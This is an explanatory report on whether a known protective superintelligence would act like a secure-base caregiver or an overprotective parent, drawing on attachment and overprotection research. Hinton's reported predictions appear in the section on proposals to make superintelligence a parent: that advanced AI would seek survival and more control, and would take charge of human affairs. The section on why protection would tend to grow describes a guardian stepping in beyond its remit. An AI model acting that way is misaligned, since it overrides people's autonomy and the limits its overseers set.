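# Secure base or overprotective parent: two models of living under a known protector

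## What attachment, overprotection and a guardian superintelligence are

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, protected humanity from serious harm, and people knew it. They might take on harder projects than they do now because failure could no longer ruin them. They might also stop attempting things that the superintelligence would always do better and more safely. Nobody has lived under such a protector, so we have to reason from similar cases, such as childhood. Children begin life in the care of someone far stronger and better informed than they are, and psychologists have studied for most of a century how that care affects a child's willingness to go out and try things.

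This work led to two bodies of research that seem to conflict. Attachment research finds that children explore more when a caregiver is available. Research on overprotection links intrusive care to anxiety and weaker autonomy. Each gives a model of life under a powerful protector, but whether either fits a guardian superintelligence depends a good deal on what the psychologists meant by their terms.

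### Attachment and exploration

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory together over some forty years. According to the theory, a child has an innate tendency to seek closeness to someone who can protect it, much as it has an innate tendency to eat. Its tie to its mother is therefore not merely a by-product of being fed.

An attachment figure is a particular person to whom someone turns for protection and comfort. Ainsworth's *Infant—Mother Attachment* (1979) explains that this need not be the natural mother. A baby may have several attachment figures, but never many, and usually shows a clear preference among them when tired or sick. Her *Object Relations, Attachment & Dependency* distinguishes attachment, which lasts through absences and bad times, from dependency, which comes and goes with the situation, so relying on someone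 for help is not enough to make them an attachment figure.

An attachment figure serves as a secure base, from which someone can go out and explore because they expect help to be available, and as a safe haven, to which they return for comfort in distress. In *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development*, Ainsworth and Bowlby (1991) traced the idea of a secure base to William Blatz, who taught Ainsworth at the University of Toronto. Blatz reasoned that children are curious, that learning anything new involves some insecurity, and that children can bear the insecurity if they can retreat to a parent when it becomes too much.

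Availability here means being reachable and willing to help when needed, even when not currently helping. The child's sense of security depends on expecting this availability. Ainsworth proposed that a baby whose signals regularly get a fitting response builds a "working model" of the mother as accessible and responsive. Her home observations gave some support to this. Securely attached babies protested less than insecure ones when their mothers left the room during an ordinary day, seemingly because they expected their mothers to be available even when out of sight.

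Exploration means investigating, trying and mastering what is new, and for an adult it includes pursuing goals. In *Attachment and Loss* (1969), Bowlby described how the young explore. A child first turns to look at a new object, then approaches it, then handles it and experiments with it, and loses interest once it is familiar. But the properties that attract a child to a new object are almost the same as those that frighten it, so alarm and interest compete, and at first alarm often wins. The child typically keeps its distance and stares for a while before coming close. Bowlby noted that a friend's presence speeds up this shift from alarm to interest, and that the mother's presence does so especially for a young creature.

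Attachment and exploration are two behavioural systems, and as one becomes more active the other becomes less so. Bowlby called them antithetic because exploring takes a child away from its mother and attachment brings it back. When something frightens the child, or the mother is called away, the child stops playing and seeks her. When it feels safe, Ainsworth wrote, it is "free to respond to the pull of novelty". Waters and Cummings (2000), in *A Secure Base From Which To Explore Close Relationships*, instead describe a single control system that tracks access to the caregiver and balances closeness against exploration. Both descriptions predict that confidence in the caregiver frees the child to explore.

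Bowlby described a behavioural system in the caregiver as well as in the child. A mother retrieves a child who cries or strays too far. While the child plays contentedly, she may leave it alone, but she keeps an eye on it and stays ready to act. A mother who could never leave a contented child alone would have the same protective impulse, but her child would have much less room to explore.

Ainsworth distinguished good care from mere attentiveness by its sensitivity, which meant noticing a child's signals, interpreting them correctly and responding promptly and appropriately. In feeding, one of the situations she examined, a sensitive mother let the baby's cues determine when the meal began, how fast it went and when it ended. A mother who keeps offering the spoon after the baby has turned away is attentive, and even generous, but not sensitive.

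### Overprotection

The New York psychiatrist David Levy made excessive care a subject of study in its own right with *Maternal overprotection* (1943). According to Time magazine, which reported on the articles in which he presented the work, he chose 20 striking cases from thousands of mothers interviewed at a child guidance institute. In Time's blunt summary, the overprotective mother has "an excess of affection" and turns her child into "a sissy or a tyrant". Because Levy selected striking cases from families who had come to a clinic, his study can show what overprotection looks like but not how often protective mothers raise ordinary children.

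Later researchers have defined overprotection more carefully, as protection and help beyond what a person's age and situation call for. "Overparenting" and "helicopter parenting" are near synonyms, though the second is used mostly for the parents of teenagers and students. *Helicopter parenting during emerging adulthood* sets the threshold where a parent's involvement exceeds what the actual dangers and the child's vulnerability warrant. By that definition, whether an act is overprotective depends on the child and the danger. Holding a three-year-old's hand at the kerb is ordinary care, but doing the same with a healthy seventeen-year-old is overprotection. To apply the idea to a superintelligence, one would have to say what dangers adults face and how well they can cope unaided.

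Overprotection differs from three related concepts. Intrusion is interrupting, directing or taking over something a person could do themselves and has not asked for help with. Autonomy support is care that backs a person's own choices and initiative, which takes more than leaving them alone. Psychological control is steering someone through guilt, shame or the withdrawal of affection, and a parent can overprotect without using it.

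The Parental Bonding Instrument, a questionnaire published in 1979 by the Australian psychiatrist Gordon Parker and two colleagues, scores parents' care and protection separately. Phrases like "an excess of affection", by contrast, treat overprotection as the result of loving a child too much. People fill in the questionnaire by describing each parent as they remember them from their first 16 years. Parker (1990), in *The Parental Bonding Instrument*, explained that it scores the two separately because earlier statistical studies of parenting had repeatedly found care and protection to be the main dimensions.

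The Parental Bonding Instrument has 25 statements, 12 about care and 13 about overprotection, and the respondent rates each from 0 (very unlike the parent) to 3 (very like). *Prejudice Formation in Childhood* gives "Appeared to understand my problems and worries" as an example from the care scale, and "Tried to control everything I did" and "Invaded my privacy" as examples from the overprotection scale. *Perceived inadequate care and excessive overprotection during childhood* describes the overprotection scale as running from control and intrusion at the high end to encouragement of autonomy and exploration at the low end. Splitting both scores into high and low yields four kinds of parent.

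| | Low overprotection | High overprotection |
|---|---|---|
| **High care** | Optimal bonding | Affectionate constraint |
| **Low care** | Neglectful parenting | Affectionless control |

*Emotion Regulation and Parental Bonding in Families of Adolescents* lists the usual cut-offs for a "high" score for mothers as 27 out of 36 for care and 13.5 out of 39 for overprotection. A mother can therefore be placed in the right-hand column, as high in overprotection, with little more than a third of the possible points.

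The top right cell matters most for a benevolent superintelligence because it holds parents who are both warm and overprotective, a combination known as affectionate constraint. Reviewing a decade of studies, Parker found that affectionless control, which is overprotection without warmth, was more common in the histories of people with any of several anxiety disorders or the milder, reactive kinds of depression. He thought affectionate constraint was more often a consequence of a child's difficulties than a cause of them, since it turned up among people with asthma, whose parents had some reason to be protective. If he was right, the worst outcomes are associated with affectionless control, and a caring protector would be responsible for less harm. His evidence consists largely of adults' memories. Siblings' and parents' accounts tended to support those memories, but Parker wanted long-term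 studies of children before drawing firmer conclusions.

### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how strongly two things go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight-line relation, at -1 one falls in the same way as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the proportion of variation the two measures share.

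Ainsworth's central claim links a mother's sensitivity to her child's security. To test it, De Wolff and van IJzendoorn (1997), in *Sensitivity and Attachment*, gathered 66 studies covering 4,176 mothers and their infants. They focused on 21 studies in which observers rated the mother's sensitivity before or at the same time as they assessed the child's security in the Strange Situation. This is a laboratory procedure of brief separations and reunions, which Ainsworth and Bell (1970) used in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation*. The correlation between sensitivity and security was 0.20, or 0.24 after correction for imprecise measurement. Since 0.24 × 0.24 is 0.058, sensitivity and security share about 6% of their variation, and the rest goes with other differences between children.

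De Wolff and van IJzendoorn warned against treating this as negligible and offered another way to picture the same number. If half of all mothers are sensitive and half of all infants are secure, a correlation of 0.24 means that 62% of the sensitive mothers' infants are secure, against 38% of the others' (50% plus or minus half of 24). These percentages are a translation of r, not counts of real babies, but most parents would care about a gap of 24 percentage points. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn also pointed out that the correlations for two widely used heart drugs, propranolol and aspirin, are 0.04 and 0.03.

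Both readings are correct. The 6% figure is more relevant to predicting how one particular child will turn out, but the second reading is more useful for understanding a protector that affected everyone at once, because a small effect on each person can add up to a large change across a population.

A correlation between mothers' sensitivity and their babies' security cannot establish that one causes the other. Sensitive mothers may also have calmer homes, for example, and the calm may be what makes their babies secure. To find out, researchers have to change how sensitive mothers are and see whether their babies' security changes too. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn cited short courses that made mothers more sensitive and could also make their infants more secure. They concluded that sensitivity is one of several causes of security.

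More recent research has found a similar figure. The *Annual Research Review* by Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026) combined later meta-analyses with a pooled sample of 37,444 and arrived at 0.25. Ainsworth's study of 26 families in Baltimore had found a much higher correlation, 0.78, but no later study with a similar design came close to that.

### The guardian

In this report, a guardian is a superintelligence that protects humanity. It is "known" in the sense that people know it exists and is generally ready to protect them, though they may not know about everything it does. For example, they might know that it stops engineered plagues without ever learning that it stopped a particular one.

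In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a different sort of protector, a "protector god". According to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Such a protector could keep people safe, but it could hardly make the doubters bolder, because they would not be counting on its help.

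The definition leaves open how much a guardian intervenes and whether it rules. One guardian might act only against threats to the survival of the species and otherwise let people make their own mistakes. Another might talk each person out of every bad investment and steep climb. A guardian might also rule, like the "benevolent dictator" on Tegmark's list, an AI that everybody knows runs society under strict rules, but protecting people doesn't require ruling them. Some of the disagreement about life under a guardian arises because people have different kinds of guardian in mind.

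Those who see a guardian superintelligence as a secure base expect people to venture more, because they could count on help if something went badly wrong. Those who see it as an overprotective parent expect it to give people more care than they need and to do things they could do for themselves, leaving them more anxious and less able to act on their own. Others reject both comparisons because they think adults and a superintelligence are too unlike a child and a parent for findings about families to apply.

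## The case that a known protector would act as a secure base

People hold back from many things they would like to attempt because they fear the consequences of failure. Someone who can count on help has less to fear. So if people knew that a superintelligence would protect them, and trusted it to do so, they should attempt more. This requires only that fear competes with exploration in adults, as it does in infants, and that expecting help weakens the fear.

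### How expected help would free people to explore

A frightened child stops exploring, goes to its attachment figure for comfort and then returns to its play. This explains why a child recovers after a fright, but not why it would dare more beforehand, as people living under a guardian would have to do. Bowlby's account of anxiety, as Ainsworth and Bowlby summarise it, can explain the extra daring. He thought that later in infancy a baby can be anxious in advance about situations that are likely to be unpleasant or in which its attachment figure is likely to become unavailable. If the prospect of being without help can frighten a child before anything has gone wrong, confidence in getting help should calm it in advance too.

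Ainsworth's teacher Blatz defined security in a way that applies more easily to adults. *From security to attachment* (van Rosmalen, 2015) explains that he meant the state of mind that goes with "a willingness to accept the consequences of one's own decisions and actions". A person could also feel secure by being confident that someone else would accept those consequences, which Blatz called dependent security. A guardian would offer this second kind. A woman might be unable to bear the consequences of a risky business failing, but she could still start it if she trusted the guardian to bear them.

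Whether she starts the business can depend on how much she trusts the protector. Suppose the business is as likely to succeed as to fail, and she would gain 10 if it succeeded and lose 30 if it failed. Her expected gain is 5 and her expected loss is 15, so she stays in her job. If she believes there is an 80% chance that a protector would cover the loss, her expected loss falls from 15 to 3, and the business becomes worth trying. The 80% is her own estimate, so if she had never heard of the protector, she would stay in her job even if the protector would have rescued her every time.

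This is why a hidden protector like Tegmark's cannot be a secure base for anyone who doubts it exists, though some research on adult couples suggests that people may still benefit from help they never notice. Trust can also be mistaken. If the woman trusts a protector that does not exist, she will start the business and have an even chance of losing the full 30. Blatz and a colleague wrote in 1931 that complete trust in parents helps a child adjust well, "provided that that trust is deserved".

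The example also shows that the effect depends heavily on what the guardian covers. A guardian that acted only against threats to the whole species would do nothing for someone who went bankrupt, so the woman's 80% would be zero. It might ease some of her dread of engineered plagues but leave her as afraid of debt and ridicule as before. A guardian that covered ordinary losses would give people much more confidence, but it would also have many more occasions to step in to prevent them. The argument is strongest for a guardian that lets people fail and then limits the damage.

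Waters and Cummings describe a development in childhood that makes it more plausible that people could feel this way about something that never held them as babies. An infant knows a caregiver only through direct experience, but older children also learn by watching. Seeing a parent reliably help a brother or sister can strengthen their confidence that the parent would help them too. They also begin to treat "my family", and perhaps larger groups, as a source of security, even when no particular person is in sight. Similarly, people might come to trust a guardian by seeing it help others. They might also lose that trust by seeing it fail, since Waters and Cummings note that evidence of adults' limitations can reduce a child's confidence in them.

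### What happened when mothers left the room

The best-known evidence that a protector's presence affects exploration comes from the Strange Situation. Ainsworth and Bell brought 56 babies, aged 49 to 51 weeks and from white, middle-class families, into an unfamiliar room with toys. Each baby went through the same eight episodes, most three minutes long, while observers recorded how much it moved about, handled the toys and looked around.

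| Episode | Who was with the baby | What the baby did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mother, and briefly an observer | Entered the room |
| 2 | Mother | Explored the most |
| 3 | Mother and a stranger | Explored much less |
| 4 | Stranger | Still explored little |
| 5 | Mother, back again | Looked around and handled toys more |
| 6 | Nobody | Explored less again |
| 7 | Stranger, back again | Explored the least |
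| 8 | Mother, back again | Mostly sought contact with her |

Ainsworth and Bell concluded that the mother's presence encouraged exploration and her absence reduced it. The strongest evidence comes from the fifth episode, when the mothers came back and the babies' exploration recovered. If the babies had merely been getting tired or bored with the toys, they would have explored less and less as the session went on. The mothers tried to interest them in the toys then, which may account for some of the recovery. But the stranger tried the same in the fourth and seventh episodes without success, so encouragement from a friendly adult was not enough.

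The third episode fits the argument less well. Exploration fell sharply because a stranger had walked in, even though the mother was still in the room. A protector's presence evidently does not cancel fear, and is only one influence on whether a baby explores. *Individual Differences in Strange Situational Behaviour of One Year Olds* (Ainsworth, 1971) describes the whole procedure as a balance. The early episodes tip it towards exploration, and the later, more stressful ones tip it towards attachment behaviour. Babies differ in how soon and how far it tips. People under a guardian would presumably differ too, and something sufficiently alarming would still stop most of them from exploring.

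A more serious limitation is that Ainsworth and Bell varied whether the mother was there, while the case for a guardian rests on whether people *expect* help. A one-year-old whose mother has just left the room can no longer see her and may also have lost confidence that she is available, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Ainsworth's home observations come closer to testing expectation, since those mothers were out of sight but presumably still within call. But she only observed the families and did not change what the babies expected.

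### A robot that calls for help

Building the mechanism is one way to check whether it is coherent. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, programmed a small humanoid robot to explore a table of coloured toys and to call for a human when it was overstimulated. They based the design on attachment theory and had to write down every rule, so readers can see exactly which parts of the theory they built in.

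The robot looks at the toys through a camera, and two neural networks learn from what it sees. A number called stimulation is higher the more the networks get wrong and have to change. A second number, arousal, lags slightly behind stimulation. About three times a second, it moves a sixth of the way towards the current stimulation. Arousal determines what the robot does.

- Below 0.4, the toys in view are familiar, and the robot steps sideways to look at others.
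- From 0.4 up to 0.6, it stays where it is and keeps learning.
- From 0.6 upwards, it stops and looks around for a human face.

A human can comfort the robot by showing their face or patting its head. Comfort lowers the robot's arousal while it lasts, and the robot goes back to exploring once its arousal is low enough. If no one comes, arousal can still fall as the networks slowly learn the scene, but the robot takes longer to move on.

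Hiolle and colleagues gave the robot two personalities that differed only in how they processed comfort. After contact ended, comfort fell at each step to 70% of its previous value in the "needy" version and to 95% in the "independent" version. After ten steps, or about three seconds, the needy version had about 3% of the comfort left and the independent version about 60%. An automatic caregiver answered every call from either version one second after the call began.

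On a table with only a few toys, both robots reached the far end in about 50 seconds. The needy one called much more often, so it needed an almost constantly present caregiver to get as far as the independent one did with occasional help. When the experimenters crowded the table with toys, the independent robot took 140 seconds to go along it twice and the needy one took 170. The needy robot spent the extra time in front of the toys and learned them more thoroughly. Hiolle and colleagues did not consider either version better, since the independent robot explored more and the needy one learned more.

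Comfort can therefore work against learning. A little comfort lowers the robot's arousal from high to medium, where it concentrates on what is in front of it. More comfort lowers arousal below 0.4, and the robot wanders off before it has learned much. In earlier experiments with a robot dog, Hiolle and Cañamero had found that a responsive human could soothe the robot so much that it left the places where it had the most to learn. If people are similar, a very reassuring guardian might lead them to try many things and master few, which would still be exploration but not the most valuable kind.

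In a third experiment, the robot kept an estimate of how reliably the human answered and adjusted itself accordingly. An experimenter answered every call for the first 150 seconds, and the robot became needier, calling more and spending more time learning. The experimenter ignored its next two calls, and the robot became more independent. When the experimenter comforted it again, about 320 seconds in, the effect lasted longer and the robot explored more.

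Reliable care made the robot more dependent and neglect made it more adventurous because of a rule that Hiolle and colleagues wrote into the program, so the result counts less against the idea of a secure base than it first appears to. Under that rule, comfort wears off faster when the human has a better record of answering, and hardly wears off at all if the human never answers. They chose it so that a robot would make fewer demands on people who didn't want to be disturbed. In Ainsworth's home observations, by contrast, babies with responsive mothers protested less. Bowlby also warned that children whose need for closeness has often gone unmet can look indifferent to their mothers, and that adults may mistake this for healthy independence.

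The robot supports one part of the argument well. Its designers showed that a few simple rules are enough to produce a cycle in which novelty causes alarm, alarm triggers a call for help, and help lets the robot explore again. But the robot calms down only as it learns what is in front of it, or after a human has shown their face or patted its head. Expecting help does not calm it, and its estimate of the human's reliability affects only how long comfort lasts after it arrives. In the terms of attachment theory, Hiolle and colleagues built a safe haven but left out the expectation that would make a known protector a secure base.

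### Whether people would have to outgrow the protector

A child who explores from a secure base learns things that should make it need the base less. This idea was central to Blatz's theory. According to van Rosmalen, Blatz thought that children have an appetite for change, much like hunger or thirst, which drives them to explore. At first they rely on their parents for security, which he called immature dependent security. Each time they explore something and learn to deal with it, they can rely a little more on themselves, and so build up independent security.

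Blatz admitted that nobody becomes completely independent. Adults also need mature dependent security, in which friends or partners use their own knowledge and skills to provide a secure base for each other. He thought that by then a person should be fully emancipated from their parents and no longer depend on them to any great extent. Those who never gain enough skill or confidence avoid the frustrations of exploring, so they don't learn and remain immaturely dependent.

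Ainsworth wrote her dissertation on measuring Blatz's kinds of security, and worked with him on and off until 1950, when she moved to London and joined Bowlby's research team. Van Rosmalen argues that she brought more of Blatz into attachment theory than historians had recognised, including the idea of the secure base. Attachment theory only partly kept Blatz's insistence on outgrowing one's parents. Bowlby rejected the view that dependence is natural in infancy and regressive afterwards. He held that attachment behaviour serves to protect people throughout their lives, and is as normal in an adult as eating.

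A guardian could not provide what Blatz called mature security, because people would have nothing comparable to give back. Unless they also became more capable in their own right, they would be like grown children who still rely on their parents. On Bowlby's view, however, there is nothing wrong with relying on a stronger protector for life, so long as the protector leaves people free to explore.

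The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Blatz thought a person could be secure to different degrees in different parts of life, such as family, work and leisure. Someone could be fully independent in her work and friendships and rely on a guardian only to stop a pandemic, much as most adults now rely on a fire brigade. Blatz's objection would apply fully only if people relied on the guardian for nearly everything. Much of the dispute about overprotection is over whether they would.

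### Proposals to make superintelligence a parent

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern AI possible, made the most prominent proposal for a superintelligence that cares for people as a parent would. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his remarks at a Las Vegas conference that August. Hinton expected any sufficiently intelligent AI to develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control. He thought attempts to dominate such a system would fail, so developers should give it "maternal instincts" instead. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

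Hinton repeated the proposal in 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported his call for maternal instincts in connection with a summit in New York, and a dispute among cognitive scientists that the call had started. In October, at a science festival in Tenerife, he again compared people and a more capable AI to a dependent child and its parent. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he asked whether a protective disposition could last in a system able to rewrite its own code. In an interview at the festival, he said developers should make AI systems "really care about us", and otherwise "we're toast".

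Hinton wants a superintelligence with maternal instincts because he thinks one without them might kill or replace us. He doesn't argue that people would attempt more under its protection, and his model of a mother with a baby doesn't cover the risks adults take, such as risking a career. In Bowlby's terms, he is proposing that developers give AI the caregiver's half of the relationship, the impulse to protect. That impulse alone would not determine how much freedom people had to explore.

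Hinton does not seem confident that a caring AI would leave people in charge of their lives. In September 2026 he said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way only when it had to, but that if it were much smarter than us it would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A parent does the same when they tie a child's shoelaces because it is quicker. So Hinton's proposal would help to provide a protector, but his prediction about how it would behave gives some support to the overprotective-parent model.

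Another version of the analogy, raised in discussions among people who work on AI alignment, is closer to Blatz's view. It compares superintelligence to a parent whose purpose is to make a growing child more autonomous. The parent provides a setting where the child can make small mistakes but not disastrous ones, and gradually withdraws support as the child becomes more competent. It also accepts that the child will have values of its own. In this analogy, the next stage is a more capable humanity, which AI helps to raise.

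This is a true secure-base model because its aim is exploration. It also resembles parenting as Waters and Cummings describe it. A parent retrieves a baby when it strays and shows it how to use a secure base. Later the parent encourages independence while still supervising, then shares the supervision with the child, and by adolescence is mostly an experienced person to talk to.

The analogy fails at the end of childhood, though. Parents can withdraw because their children catch up with them, and humanity would have little prospect of catching up with a superintelligence. If the guardian waited until people could protect themselves as well as it could, it would never withdraw. It would have to use a different test, such as whether people could do a task well enough by their own standards, and then stop helping with that task even though it could do better. It could hand over one activity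 after another this way and keep only the protection against disasters. Parents do some of this when they let a teenager cook a worse dinner than they would. But parents also stop helping because they have to work and sleep, and a superintelligence would have no such reasons to stop.

### Whether the secure base is a Western ideal

All of this assumes that people everywhere want to explore and that security frees them to do it. In 2000 the psychologist Fred Rothbaum and four colleagues challenged that assumption by comparing the United States with Japan. They argued that attachment researchers had built American ideals of autonomy and individuality into their measures. In Japan, they wrote, people associate a close bond more with a child's comfortable reliance on its mother than with its readiness to leave her and explore the room. An American mother shows sensitivity by waiting for her baby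 to signal a need and then responding, while a Japanese mother may show it by anticipating the need.

In 2018 the German psychologist Heidi Keller raised a broader objection, that attachment theory treats the Western middle-class family, in which one mother follows one child's lead, as the standard for the whole species. In many farming communities, several people, including older children, look after a child, and adults expect to direct the child. A researcher who looked there for a mother sensitively following her baby's cues could easily conclude that the child was poorly cared for.

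If Rothbaum and Keller are right, a guardian might make people more adventurous in Toronto but have quite a different effect in Sapporo. It would also be hard to define a guardian that is available without intruding, since people would differ on whether unrequested help is intrusive or considerate.

The evidence on the other side is substantial. Ainsworth saw babies in Ugandan villages use their mothers as a base for exploring before she studied any in Baltimore, although she had already spent years with Blatz and knew what to look for. In 1988 Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg compared nearly 2,000 Strange Situation classifications from eight countries, including Japan, China and Israel. Secure attachment was the most common pattern in every country, and samples differed about one and a half times as much within countries as between them. This is good evidence that secure attachment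 is common in many places, but it is a weaker answer to Rothbaum, because every study used the American procedure whose assumptions he questioned.

Germán Posada and colleagues came closer to answering him in 1995. They asked experts in seven countries, including Japan, China and Colombia, to sort 90 descriptions of behaviour by how well each fitted a child who makes good use of a secure base. The experts' answers were very similar across countries. When mothers in the same countries described their ideal child, their descriptions were much like the experts' descriptions of a secure child. So the idea of going out to explore and coming back for comfort does not seem foreign to Japanese or Colombian mothers. But these answers came from experts and from mothers who were easy to recruit, not from the farming families Keller had in mind.

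Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate how children behave from what their parents value. Children in most places may explore more when they feel secure, even if some parents take more pride in a child's closeness or obedience than in its exploring. This is compatible with Waters and Cummings's view that every human infant inherits certain learning biases and builds an attachment system from those biases and its experience with the people around it. They also insist that researchers check their measures against children's everyday behaviour in each culture before relying on them.

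The argument for a guardian requires a common link between security and exploration, which probably exists, even if people explore in different ways and to different degrees. Someone with less to fear might start a company, stand up to a domineering uncle or take in a relative's children. Keller's work, however, weakens the idea of a single all-important protector. Where children get their security from a dozen relatives and neighbours, a guardian would be one more source of help, and its arrival might change less than it would for people who have nobody else.

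## The case that a known protector would act as an overprotective parent

A woman who starts a risky business because a guardian would cover her losses still has to run it, and she will learn much of what she knows from things going wrong. A guardian that cared about her could prevent most of those problems. It could warn her about a supplier who never delivers, then find her a better one, then negotiate the contract. Each piece of help would benefit her at the time, but after ten years she might own a thriving business and have little idea how to run it.

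People who expect a protector to resemble an overprotective parent argue that if it can prevent disasters, it will find it hard not to prevent smaller harms too. They also think constant rescue teaches people that the world is dangerous and that they cannot cope with it, which could leave them more timid than if nobody had protected them.

### Why protection would tend to grow

Suppose a guardian starts by stopping only threats to the survival of the species. Once it has dealt with engineered plagues and nuclear war, the worst harms left include earthquakes and cancer, followed by car crashes and house fires. The reason for each step also supports the next. If the guardian stops a pandemic because it cares about the people who would die, it has the same reason to save one drowning child. If it let the child drown, the parents would want to know why.

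Human protectors limit their help partly because helping takes time and effort. A lifeguard can watch only one beach, but a superintelligence might be able to make an extra rescue with almost no effort. The public would also press for more rescues, because the benefits are immediate and obvious while the harms are gradual and hard to see. A town would grieve for a drowned child and demand action, but it would not grieve if protection kept its other children from learning to judge deep water.

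This drift isn't inevitable. A guardian could count people's independence among the things worth protecting, and it would presumably foresee the gradual harm of overprotection better than a parent does. It might also lack the anxiety that is one reason parents overprotect. Clarke, Cooper and Creswell (2013), in *The Parental Overprotection Scale*, studied 90 children aged 7 to 12, 60 of them with an anxiety disorder, and their mothers. In one task, the child had five minutes to solve two difficult puzzles while the mother held the solutions, with instructions to use them only if the child really needed help. Mothers who described themselves as more protective on a questionnaire were also more overprotective during the puzzles, for example by placing the pieces themselves or soothing a child who wasn't upset. Their questionnaire scores were linked to their own anxiety, but not significantly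 to their children's.

If overprotection comes largely from a parent's fear, a superintelligence that felt no fear might find it easier to let people solve their own problems. But it would always know the solutions, and it could have other reasons to use them. Hinton predicts that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, and for that to happen it would only need to prefer getting things done.

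### How rescue could lead to anxiety

In *The Development of Anxiety* (1998), the psychologists Bruce Chorpita and David Barlow gave an influential account of how this might happen. Children learn from experience how much their own actions affect what happens to them. A child whose parents open every stiff door has fewer chances to learn that pushing harder works, and may come to expect that events are out of their control. Chorpita and Barlow thought that this expectation shapes how the child interprets later events and leaves them vulnerable to anxiety. Schleider, Velez and colleagues similarly write that children who see their parents as highly controlling may conclude that the world is dangerous and that they can't handle its problems.

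Chorpita and Barlow drew partly on an experiment with infant rhesus monkeys that Susan Mineka and two colleagues published in 1986. Some of the monkeys could get food, water and treats by operating devices in their cages. Others received the same things at the same times whatever they did. When the researchers later showed them a mechanical toy monster, the monkeys that had been in control were less afraid. They also explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily. Since both groups had received the same supplies, the difference came from whether the monkeys had obtained them themselves.

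That result weakens the hope that a guardian could make people bold by providing for them. However, the subjects were infant monkeys, and the researchers varied their control over treats, not whether they were rescued from danger. An adult who grew up solving problems before the guardian arrived would already have the sense of control that the second group of monkeys never developed.

The Australian psychologist Ronald Rapee, in models he developed from the late 1990s with Jennifer Hudson and others, put more weight on the child's temperament. Some children are wary of anything new from infancy. When their parents see their distress and step in, the children avoid what they feared and never learn to manage it, so the parents have to step in again. *Parenting as a Moderator of the Relation Between Child Inhibited Temperament*, a review of research on such children, describes this as a cycle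 in which their inhibition leads caregivers to overprotect them, which reinforces the inhibition.

The whole cycle can happen during an ordinary errand. Suppose a nine-year-old boy is nervous about buying bread at the corner shop. His father walks there with him, sees him hang back at the door, and goes in to buy the bread himself. The boy feels better at once, which makes him more likely to hang back again. He also notices that his father, who knows about shops, seems to think he can't manage this one. And he doesn't find out that the shopkeeper would have waited while he counted his coins, or that if he had dropped them he could have picked them up again.

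The next week the boy is no better at buying bread, and he has slightly more reason to think he can't do it. He says he has a stomach ache. His father sees that his distress is real and stops asking. By the time the boy is twelve, his friends are taking the bus into town. He has never paid for anything or asked a stranger a question, so the bus frightens him much more than it frightens them, and his father drives him. Each time, the father responded reasonably to his son's fear, but his response helped to make the boy afraid the next time.

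If the father had waited outside the shop, he would have been just as available, but the boy would have had to try. The harm in this example comes from the father taking over.

A guardian might start the same cycle in adults. Someone who dreads confronting her landlord could let the guardian negotiate for her, then find her employer harder to face as well. The guardian's warnings would also be harder to dismiss than a parent's. Teenagers learn to ignore a mother who fusses about everything, but ignoring a superintelligence that was nearly always right would be foolish.

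A guardian that is right about danger can also reassure people. If it warned them only about real dangers, they could take its silence as a sign that what they were doing was safe. They might become careless, but they would have less reason to be anxious. So a guardian would make the world seem more dangerous than it is only if it intervened more than the dangers warranted. Even if it never did, it could make people feel incapable by leaving them too little to do.

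Some evidence suggests that the cycle occurs in families. *Prediction of anxiety symptoms in preschool-aged children* followed young children for 12 months and found, from fathers' reports, that earlier overprotection predicted later anxiety. The mothers' reports showed influence in both directions, according to Rapee, Creswell and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety disorders in children and adolescents*. The cycle predicts this two-way influence, but parents rated both their own behaviour and their child's anxiety, so one rating may have influenced the other.

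Every step in the story of the boy and the shop is plausible, but the evidence for the steps in between is weaker. *Parental Overprotection and Locus of Control as the Mechanisms Explaining the Relationship* tested whether controlling parents have more anxious children because those parents are also overprotective and tend to see events as outside their control. In one sample, the full path from controlling parenting to the child's anxiety was not significant for mothers or fathers. This tests Chorpita and Barlow's account only indirectly, because their account concerns the child's sense of control and the study measured the parents'. Rapee and colleagues also found inconsistent support for the idea that overprotection does the most harm to temperamentally fearful children.

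### How strong the link is

*Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) combined the results of 52 articles about young adults, whose average age was around 20. Overparenting had a correlation of 0.14 with anxiety and 0.15 with depression. The figures were much the same for richer and poorer families, across cultures, and for sons and daughters.

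These effects are small. A correlation of 0.14 means that overparenting and anxiety share about 2% of their variation. Converting it to percentages, as De Wolff and van IJzendoorn did with their own result, would give 57% of overprotected young people anxious, compared with 43% of the others. That gap is narrower than the one they gave for sensitive mothers and secure babies, though the two comparisons involve different ages and outcomes, so they can't settle which model is better.

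A second meta-analysis, *Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring* (2025), covered 44 studies with 21,607 participants and included research published in Chinese. It found correlations of 0.16 with anxiety and 0.20 with depression. Both teams could draw on many of the same studies, so the second result is only partly independent of the first. Still, the second result makes it less likely that the link exists only because researchers publish positive findings. A statistical check suggested some bias in the studies of anxiety, but correcting for it raised the correlation to 0.19.

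The same meta-analysis found that young people with overprotective parents were very slightly *more* satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.09), which the overprotective-parent model does not obviously predict. This came mainly from non-Western samples, where the correlation was 0.15. One explanation is that people there are more likely to take a parent's close involvement as warmth. If the finding holds up, overprotection can go with being both somewhat more anxious and somewhat more content. It would be hard to argue against a guardian that had this effect, because most of the people living under it would say they were happy with the arrangement.

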